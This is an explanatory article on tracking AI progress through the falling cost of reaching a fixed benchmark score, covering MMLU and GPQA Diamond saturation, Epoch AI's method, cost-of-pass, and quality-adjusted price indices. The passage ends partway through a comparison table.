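# The falling cost of a fixed benchmark score as a measure of AI progress

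## Why accuracy scores run out and what it means to track cost instead

The cost of a fixed benchmark score is the lowest cost, at a given date, of running any available AI model that reaches a chosen score on a chosen test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage of right answers. For years people tracked the progress of language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which read and write text) by the best score. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, that score can barely rise, however much the models improve. The cost of reaching it can still fall, so tracking that cost looks like a way to keep measuring progress.

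### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a test that soon became standard. They wanted it to last, because models had matched or beaten people on two earlier language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and 14,079 of them count towards a model's score. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%.

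Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, got 34.5% on the test. The usual figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on 95th-percentile scores on the real exams behind the questions (around 87% for the medical ones) and made educated guesses where they had no such score. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020, and the smaller versions did no better than chance.

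GPQA is a harder benchmark that David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues built from graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They meant it to be "Google-proof", so that someone outside the field would get stuck even with a search engine. A sample question in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from an independent tester, asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell two short-lived quantum states apart. GPQA questions also have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

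Testers mostly use Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Two experts in the field and three skilled non-experts tried each question the team collected. A question entered Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear slip. According to Vals AI, a second condition was that at least two of the three non-experts got it wrong.

That procedure makes it hard to give a human score for Diamond. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, gives 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. But the 65% is for the whole collection before any filtering, according to an NYU post by one of GPQA's makers. Experts would presumably do much better on Diamond, since its questions were chosen partly because experts had answered them correctly.

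### Ceilings and saturation

Some of the official answers on these tests are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole test contain errors. Some questions refer to missing material, such as an "equation 16" from a lost textbook page. Others have two correct options or none, and some have the wrong letter in the answer key. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

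A model with perfect knowledge would lose a point wherever the answer key is wrong, so a benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it can usefully record, is often below 100%. If the model lost a point on every faulty MMLU question, the ceiling would be about 93.5%. This figure is rough, because a good reader may still be able to answer a badly worded question.

The NYU post estimates GPQA's ceiling from how often experts agreed with the question's writer, which was 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the expert described having made a mistake, which suggests that the question was sound. That adds about 9 percentage points (a quarter of 35) and puts the ceiling for the whole collection at 74%. The ceiling for Diamond lies somewhere between 74% and 100%. The post's guess is that few bad questions got into Diamond, since an expert would have had to reach the official answer for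 the wrong reasons, but it has no measurement of how often that happened.

Models can score above such a ceiling. Question writers share common misconceptions, and a typing error may leave the intended answer obvious, so a model can get good at picking the answer marked correct in the key. According to the NYU post, a higher score past the ceiling increasingly reflects skill at predicting the writers' mistakes. Memorisation can also raise scores. Gema and colleagues suspect it in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. This problem is known as contamination, which means that the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data.

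Errors in benchmark questions can also distort rankings when scores are well below the ceiling. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on Gema and colleagues' full sample of virology questions, but first when only the questions without errors were counted.

Gema and colleagues also saw the models' ranking change in the other subjects with many errors. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a similar jump on another benchmark, where DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after reviewers revised the questions.

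A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. MMLU and GPQA Diamond are both saturated. The highest well-documented MMLU score is 93.3%, by OpenAI's o3 at its highest effort setting. This result is old and comes from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table that the company stopped updating for new models in July 2025. The score is above the estimate for human experts and within a fraction of a point of the rough ceiling.

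The highest GPQA Diamond score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, the top ten models listed by Vals AI scored between 93.18% and 95.45%, a spread of fewer than five questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, along with many other reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding.

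Harder tests delay saturation, but for less time than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that their makers expected to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a research collaboration on AI evaluation, found that tests with open-ended answers resist saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. It considers saturation most dangerous when a test has known flaws, because people may then treat an open question about capability as settled.

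### What it costs to run a model

A benchmark score doesn't show how much it cost to achieve. Companies that run models for customers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. They quote prices per million tokens, usually with a higher price for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text the customer sends). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

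The bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Reasoning models write out long intermediate work before they answer, all of which counts as output. Vals AI tested Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond with and without this step. The model used about 10,500 tokens per question and scored 85.86% with it, compared with about 2,000 tokens and 79.55% without it. The step raised the score by about six points but used more than five times as many tokens, at the same price per token.

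The price also depends on who can sell the model. Only the developer and its partners can offer a closed model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, so any provider can run it and compete on price.

### Holding the score fixed

To track cost, one picks a score, the threshold, and looks at each date for the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. The analysis turned out to be one of its most popular short pieces of the year, by the count in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. One of its thresholds was 86% on MMLU, the score of the first GPT-4. These models set the successive low prices:

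| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | $2.19 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 88% |

In just under two years the price fell by a factor of about 200. The best MMLU score in Epoch AI's table rose by two points over the same period, so someone who followed only the scores would have seen very little progress.

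By then, Appenzeller (2024) had already named the idea "LLMflation" in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Guido Appenzeller used old prices from the Internet Archive to find the monthly price of the cheapest model that scored at least 42% on MMLU. In November 2021 the only such model was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at $0.06. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83%, it had fallen about 62-fold since March 2023, or roughly twelvefold a year.

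Appenzeller acknowledged that the search covered only a few developers' models and that a developer can train a model on MMLU's questions, by accident or on purpose. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in technology companies, and the post ends with the claim that it is a great time to be an entrepreneur. The post is therefore an investor's case for a market as well as a measurement of prices, though none of this makes the prices wrong.

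Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the same rate in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compared this with Moore's law, the old trend in computer chips, which he put at a doubling every 18 months (about 1.6-fold a year).

Altman's example is less well supported than the general claim. He says the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but Epoch AI's table shows a fivefold fall. A 150-fold fall fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024 at $0.26. GPT-4o mini is not on Epoch AI's list of models that match GPT-4 on MMLU, but it scored 48% on the hardest level of a mathematics test where a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 23%. Whether it offers the same "level of AI" as GPT-4 therefore depends on which test is used to compare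 them.

Tenfold a year is a round number, and measured rates vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a five- to tenfold yearly fall, while Epoch AI's figures range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the threshold. A fast fall is not enough to make cost a good measure of progress. One open question is whether the measure has no ceiling. A price can in principle keep halving, but computers need power, and Altman wrote in June 2025 that the cost of intelligence should eventually settle near the cost of electricity.

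The other question is whether falling costs can replace frontier scores, the best scores any model has reached by a given date, regardless of cost. A 2024 observation by Appenzeller is a reason for caution. OpenAI's leading model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch, even though GPT-3's level of performance had become a thousand times cheaper.

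## How the cost of a fixed score is defined and calculated

Write C(s, t) for the cost of reaching score s at date t. The calculation needs a list of the models on sale by that date, each one's score on the benchmark, and each one's cost:

C(s, t) = the minimum of c(m, t) over all models m available by date t with S(m) ≥ s

Here S(m) is the score of model m and c(m, t) is its cost at date t. If no model has reached s yet, C is undefined.

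On any given date, reaching a higher threshold can't cost less than reaching a lower one, because every model that reaches 50% also reaches 33%. New releases can only lower C or leave it unchanged. C rises only if a provider raises a price or withdraws a model.

The formula doesn't define cost, which could mean the price of a million tokens or the total charge for answering one question. The two can move in opposite directions.

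### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis measured cost as the price per million tokens. It averaged the input and output prices, giving input three times the weight. For Claude Opus 4.5, which charges $5 for input and $25 for output, that comes to (3 × 5 + 25) / 4 = $10. If a model's price changed after release, Epoch AI entered the model again with the new price and date.

If a developer sold its own model, Epoch AI used the developer's price. For models that only other companies sold, such as Meta's Llama, it used the median price across providers. This differs slightly from the definition above, because a customer could have chosen the cheapest provider.

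The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the thresholds. Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. The published ones for GPQA Diamond are 33% (GPT-4), 50% (GPT-4 Turbo), 53% (GPT-4o) and 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).
2. Go through the models in order of release. Keep a model if it reaches the threshold and is cheaper than every earlier model that reached it.
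3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date. A straight line on this scale means that the price falls by the same factor every year. Epoch AI also tried a straight line through the prices themselves, which fitted much worse. It dropped any series with fewer than four models.
4. Read the annual factor off the slope. If the base-10 logarithm of the price falls by b each year, the price falls 10^b-fold.

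### A worked example

These are the models that Epoch AI kept for the 33% threshold on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4's score:

| Model | Release | Actual price | Price on the fitted line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | $37.50 | $53.03 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | $15.00 | $4.68 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | $6.00 | $1.49 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | $0.50 | $1.38 | 33% |
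| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | $0.13 | $0.70 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | $0.12 | $0.08 | 53% |

The series covers 640 days, or about 1.75 years. Over that time the fitted price falls from $53.03 to $0.08, a factor of about 660. The 1.75th root of 660 is about 40, so the fitted price falls about 40-fold a year. The actual prices at the two ends, $37.50 and $0.12, differ by a factor of 312, or about 26-fold a year.

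The two rates differ because the price didn't fall steadily. It dropped about sixfold in the first year, then nearly fiftyfold in eleven weeks, and then hardly moved for seven months. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large are therefore well above the fitted line, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash are well below it. Those four models don't affect the rate calculated from the end points, but they make the fitted line steeper, so it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

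Using all six prices is probably better than using two, but the fitted rate still depends on where the series ends. If it had ended with Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024, the same fit would have given roughly 75-fold a year, and the first and last prices alone would have given about 130-fold. The calculation also leaves out any time since the last record low price. Epoch AI's data run to 5 February 2025, and no qualifying model had undercut Phi 4 by then. Counting the eight weeks between Phi 4 and that date would lower the rate based on the first and last prices to about 21-fold a year.

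The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the first version of GPT-4, so it assumed the same score as for the June 2023 version. Claude 3 Haiku barely qualifies, and the standard error on such a score is about 3 percentage points. Without Haiku, two other models would enter the series, at $1.20 and $0.89, but the fitted rate would stay near 40-fold.

The threshold is a minimum, so the cheapest qualifying model may score much higher than the model that set it. Phi 4 scores 20 points more than GPT-4. Phi 4 is also the last entry in Epoch AI's series for the 50% and 53% thresholds, at the same $0.12.

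### Converting between rates

Some authors report the fall in cost as an annual factor, others as a quarterly percentage or a halving time. If the cost falls by a factor of F each year, it falls by 100 × (1 − F^(−1/4)) percent each quarter and halves every 12 × log 2 / log F months.

| Annual factor | Fall per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 12 months |
| 10 | 44% | 3.6 months |
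| 13 | 47% | 3.2 months |
| 40 | 60% | 2.3 months |
| 900 | 82% | 1.2 months |

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a later report for Epoch AI, gives a central rate of decline of 47% per quarter. At that rate, 53% of the cost remains after one quarter and about 8% (0.53⁴) after four.

Annual percentages are a poor way to compare rates this fast. A tenfold fall is 90%, a 40-fold fall is 97.5% and a 900-fold fall is 99.9%, so very different rates look almost alike.

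### One fit for all scores

Six prices are not many for a fit. *The Price of Progress* has 138 price points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, because it doesn't treat each threshold separately. It fits one equation to models with different scores:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score. With natural logarithms, cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is about the same change in logit as going from 50% to 68%.

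Before the main fit, the study removes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The remaining models form a Pareto frontier and matter most to a buyer who cares only about cost and the score on that benchmark.

Using a single β₂ means assuming that cost falls equally fast at every score. In the study's separate fits for different score ranges, high scores got cheaper much faster than low ones, which casts doubt on this assumption. The pooled rate is therefore an average over scores, whereas Epoch AI's procedure gives a separate rate for each threshold.

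### Price per token and evaluation cost

Evaluation cost is what a customer pays to have a model answer the benchmark's questions. For one question it is

(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose an ordinary model costs $10 per million output tokens and generates 1,000 tokens per answer. Ignoring input tokens, each question costs 1 cent. A year later, a reasoning model is released at $2 per million output tokens, but it generates 20,000 tokens per answer, so each question costs 4 cents. If both models reach the threshold score, a series based on price per token would show a fivefold fall, while one based on evaluation cost would show no change because the older model is still the cheapest way to get the score.

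This example is invented, but real models show a similar pattern. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) paid less than half as much per token for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini as for GPT-4o. But on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, o1-mini cost about 7 cents per question and GPT-4o about 1 cent. The reasoning model did score much higher, 53% against 15%.

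Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis for this reason. For the remaining models, it used its own token counts to check whether evaluation costs had fallen about as fast as prices per token. Among the six trends it could compare, the gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where evaluation cost fell 200-fold a year and price per token fell 400-fold. Epoch AI called the two measures similar, which is fair given that price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but a factor of two is still large for a forecast.

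Leaving out reasoning models makes less sense now that so many leading models reason. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen, so the price per completed task has stopped falling. C(s, t) can still fall, because Zhu measures what buyers pay per task with the models they use, while C(s, t) follows only the cheapest model that reaches an old score.

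Price per token and evaluation cost are both what the customer pays, not what the provider spends to run the model. So they include the provider's profit, or leave out part of the provider's cost if it sells at a loss.

### The cost of a correct answer

A cheap model that is often wrong may need several attempts. Erol and colleagues measure the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which they call cost-of-pass. For model m and problem p,

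v(m, p) = c(m, p) / R(m, p)

where c is the cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 2 cents and one in four succeeds, a correct answer takes four attempts on average and costs 8 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

The idea comes from production economics, where Michael Farrell described in 1957 how to find the lowest cost at which any producer can make a given amount of output. Erol and colleagues treat a model as a producer whose output is sometimes wrong. They take the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models for each problem, then average these costs across the benchmark.

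A single unsolved problem would make the average cost of a correct answer infinite, so the calculation includes a human expert as a fallback. The expert is assumed to be almost always right and to charge by the hour. The expert's fee is about $58 for a GPQA Diamond question (35 minutes at $100 an hour), up to $20 for an AIME problem, and at most 2 cents for a two-digit addition. The $58 is a rough estimate because 35 minutes is about how long skilled non-experts spent on each question.

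The expert's fee can be much larger than the cost of running the models. Ten models were each run eight times on up to 128 questions from each benchmark. OpenAI's o1 cost about 25 cents per attempt on GPQA Diamond and was right 74% of the time. But when o1 and the expert were the only options, a correct answer cost $8.07 on average. A question that o1 solved once in eight attempts would cost only about $2, so most of the $8.07 must be the expert's fee for questions that o1 never solved.

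The formula also assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer. That is reasonable for a program that must pass a set of tests, but not for a multiple-choice science question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 18% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. Yet making it available alongside the expert cut the average cost of a correct answer from $58 to $18.58, because attempts cost almost nothing and the questions have only four options. Eight random guesses have a 90% chance of including the right option at least once.

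Cost-of-pass and C(s, t) can rank models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B scores 18%, so C(s, t) excludes it at a 33% threshold, however little it costs.

The rates aren't directly comparable either. Erol and colleagues fit the falling cost with the curve ae^(−bt) + c, where c is a floor that the cost approaches but doesn't cross. Their halving times describe only the part of the cost above that floor. For MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the halving time was 2.6 months, which *The Price of Progress* converts to a 24.5-fold fall per year. The arithmetic is right, but the total cost fell more slowly than that unless the floor was zero.

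### When one model has many scores

Customers can often choose how much work a reasoning model does, so the model has a curve of scores against cost instead of the single score and cost that each model has had so far.

Vals AI's two tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond give two points on a curve of score against cost. At the model's output price, a score of about 80% without reasoning cost at most 5 cents per question, and a score of about 86% with reasoning cost at most 26 cents. Both settings reach a threshold of 75%, so the cheaper one sets its cost. Only the setting with reasoning reaches 85%, and neither reaches 90%.

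When models can run at several settings, the cost of score s is the minimum over every combination of model and setting. Each model's cost for s is the lowest spending at which its curve of score against spending reaches s.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow, let them submit many answers to each task, and recorded how the score rose with the number of tokens used.

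Raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens per task added an average of 12 percentage points to scores on Humanity's Last Exam, excluding its multiple-choice questions. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also rose by about 12 points when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, though that test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench Hard, a test of medical advice, scores rose by only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens.

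A test at a single limit can therefore give the wrong C(s, t). If the limit is too low, the calculation leaves out a model that could reach the threshold with more tokens. If testers run a model only at its highest setting, they overstate what it costs to reach an easy score.

These curves somewhat overstate the models' performance. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, so a curve could never go down as the model used more tokens. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 15 points with that feedback and 8 without it. A customer usually has to choose one answer and has nobody to check it. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The curves show token use, which has to be multiplied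 by each model's prices to get a cost.

Epoch AI's 2026 report uses curves in dollars. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), defines the "price of thought" as what it costs an AI to reach a particular benchmark score, and gives this cost per question. According to *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the report draws a curve for each model and takes the lowest cost on any curve at the chosen score. This lets Epoch AI include the reasoning models that it left out in 2025.

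### The price of light

Economists faced a version of this problem long before language models. They measure inflation by following the price of the same product over time, which is difficult when people switch to a different product. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travellers who switch from ships to aeroplanes. If they willingly pay twice as much for a faster journey, it would be odd to record that the price of the journey has doubled.

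In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of what people wanted from a product. He chose lighting because light stays the same whatever produces it. His unit was the lumen-hour, which is one lumen of light for one hour. A candle gives 13 lumens, so a single candle would take about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours.

HumanProgress, a website on long-run living standards, reports Nordhaus's estimate that people in the Stone Age had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. Much of the later gain came from better lamps. An electric bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883, and a compact fluorescent lamp gave 68 in 1992. The price of electricity alone doesn't reflect that 26-fold improvement. Similarly, the price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens an answer takes.

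Nordhaus found that, relative to this "true" price of light, a traditional price index had overstated price growth since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. A later study, *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800.

A benchmark score is a weaker unit of measurement than a lumen-hour. Two models with the same score may get different questions right. Scores also don't add up as light does. Two candles give twice as much light as one, but combining two models that each score 33% doesn't make one that scores 66%.

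Economists use the term "quality-adjusted price" for a price that accounts for such changes in the product. One way to estimate it is with a hedonic regression, which relates the prices of many products to their quality and the date. The regression estimates how price changes over time when quality stays the same. The equation in *The Price of Progress* has this form, with one benchmark score as the measure of quality.

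Zhu builds a broader, quality-adjusted price index for AI. It uses 21,024 prices for 3,208 models and combines 4,605 benchmark scores into one estimate of each model's capability. Zhu also calculates a matched-model index, the kind that statistical agencies use for software, which compares each model's price only with that same model's earlier price. If a new model is better and cheaper but the old one keeps its price, a matched-model index shows no fall. Over 2025 and 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%, while the quality-adjusted index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half (e^0.73 is about 2.1).

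Even the quality-adjusted rate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu recalculated the index without the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year. It moved because removing those benchmarks changed the estimated quality gaps between models, and a quality-adjusted price depends on the size of those gaps as well as on the ranking.

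## How fast the cost of a fixed score has fallen

The latest large estimate comes from Epoch AI. In September 2026, Roodman and Luke Emberson estimated that the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This rate is an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and it is close to the tenfold a year that Appenzeller and Altman gave.

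The estimate is best supported for the past three years. Roodman and Bye write that the cost has been falling for five years, but their evidence from before 2023, which goes back to GPT-3's full release in November 2021, is coarser. They consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact.

Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics. The decline wasn't always steady. Costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), a news article about the report.

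The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls by 66% per quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% per quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They describe the later fall as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but on a logarithmic scale it is about a third as fast. The average of 13-fold a year is therefore too low for a score that a model has just reached and too high for one reached two years ago.

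### The GPQA Diamond example

Roodman and Bye illustrate the fall with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In early 2025, that score cost about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. Running all 198 questions once would have cost about $59 at the start and $0.08 at the end.

That is roughly 85-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold. The score was still new in early 2025, which explains part of the difference. But the example is unusually fast even for a new score. If the cost of a score fell at a rate that slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, it would fall only a little over 100-fold in the first 18 months.

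Its starting point is also a problem. Roodman and Bye say the first model was o3, released on 31 January 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, and TechSpot repeat the January date. But OpenAI released o3-mini that day, a smaller model that first appears in Zhu's price data in February 2025. The full o3 came out in April.

The cost of 30 cents per question fits o3 better than o3-mini. At o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents would buy nearly 70,000 tokens, more than six times what Claude Opus 4.5 used per question with reasoning. At o3's launch price of $40, it would buy 7,500. So the date is probably wrong, rather than the model. If so, the cost fell over about 15 months, at a rate closer to 180-fold a year.

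The starting cost is plausible, since Erol and colleagues paid about 25 cents per attempt for o1, which scored 74%. The exact threshold is less clear. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI tracked models scoring at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond. That score is exactly three quarters of the way from random guessing (25%) to a perfect score, so the "75%" may be the same threshold after a correction for guessing.

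### Slower rates in *The Price of Progress*

*The Price of Progress* also measures evaluation cost, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It covers GPQA Diamond, a practice version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in software projects. The main estimates use only models on the Pareto frontier:

| Benchmark | Annual factor, frontier models | 90% interval | Price points | Annual factor, all models |
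|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 | 1.6 |

A factor below 1 means that the cost rose. With only 13 price points, the SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with anything from a rising cost to a 32-fold yearly fall. The AIME interval includes Roodman and Bye's 16- to 19-fold decline for mathematics, and both studies found relatively fast declines there. The GPQA Diamond interval ends just below Epoch AI's 13-fold average, but that average also covers other benchmarks.

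Costs fell more slowly when the study included models off the frontier. According to the study, this is because many developers aim for something other than a cheap score on these benchmarks, such as faster answers or better performance on other tasks.

The study also fitted separate trends for different ranges of GPQA Diamond scores. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. For scores between 40% and 60%, the cost dropped too suddenly for a steady exponential decline to fit well.

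These rates may be slightly too high because the study leaves out price increases, which mostly happen when a cheap provider stops offering an old model. A buyer who still wanted that model would have had to pay more.

### Faster rates in price per token

In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across 21 trends on six benchmarks. The median, calculated from the fitted prices in its data table, is just under 50-fold a year.

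The 900-fold figure comes from the 53% threshold on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o reached that score in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 reached it in December 2024 at $0.12, so the price fell about 63-fold in seven months. Extending that pace to a full year gives a drop of about 900-fold, based on a fit to four models. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

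According to the conversion of Erol and colleagues' results in *The Price of Progress*, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME problems. Both rates apply only to the part of the cost above the fitted floor.

### Coding tasks and ARC-AGI-1

WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. A model writes code for each one and can revise it over five rounds. In June 2023, GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task. By the summer of 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, matched GPT-4's score for about 0.14 cents per task, less than 1/400 of the cost.

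At 5-point steps between 5% and 55%, the cost of reaching a given WeirdML score halved about every two months, or fell roughly 65-fold a year. That estimate depends on how the trend line is fitted. A standard regression, which treats the dates as exact and the costs as scattered around the trend, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold fall a year. Reversing those assumptions gives 1.7 months, or about 146-fold a year. The two-month figure allows for scatter in both dates and costs.

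The prices also date from the summer of 2025, even for models released two years earlier. This matters little for closed models, whose prices usually stay the same, but more for open-weight models, whose providers may have cut prices since release.

Estimates of the rate of decline can be very unreliable with less data, as they are for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Its results cover only about a year and include few of the small, cheap models that might reach the lower scores. Depending on the fit, the cost halves every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, or falls by a factor of about 31, 365 or 3,200 per year. The data support the claim that the cost fell quickly, but give little support for any particular rate.

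ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year*, Ghauri (2025) compares two costs from the leaderboard of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. A score of about 75% cost about $200 per task with o3-preview, which used millions of tokens. A year later, the same score cost $0.67 per task with GPT-5.1, about 300 times less.

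This comparison is weaker evidence than a fitted trend because it comes from a short opinion post and covers only two models. OpenAI also hadn't put o3-preview on sale, so nobody could buy the score at the starting cost. The result also depends on the effort setting. *The Price of Progress* reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI. A comparison starting from that run would need a higher score threshold and would measure a different fall in cost.

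*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It finds that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before, and says the decline is accelerating.

### Zhu's much lower rate

Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell far more slowly than any of these measures. Zhu's main estimate, which covers January 2025 to July 2026, is a fall of 0.51 log points a year, or about 40% (1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold). Including August 2026 raises the rate to 0.73 log points a year, but the main estimate leaves that month out because its prices came from a different source.

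Most of this index's decline came in February, May and September 2025, when new models entered the market. February and September account for half of the decline. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were among the models that entered in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were among those that entered in September. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Unlike C(s, t), the index covers the whole range of models on sale. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which fell only 1.6-fold a year. For a higher level, it fell 2.3-fold a year, though this rate is much less precise because the models' capabilities are uncertain.

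Zhu's estimate also depends on how the models are weighted. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year (interval 3- to 16-fold) when each model counted equally, and about 22-fold (5- to 58-fold) when models were weighted by the tokens people used. The intervals are wide, and all the models came from a single marketplace. Still, quality-adjusted prices seem to have fallen faster for the models people used most than a simple average over all models on sale suggests.

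An earlier OECD price index, which also covers models for images and other media, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Zhu converts this to 0.88 log points a year, or about a 2.4-fold fall each year.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Cost measured | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Per question, five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a benchmark | April 2024–November 2025 | 4.7 to 11.7 |
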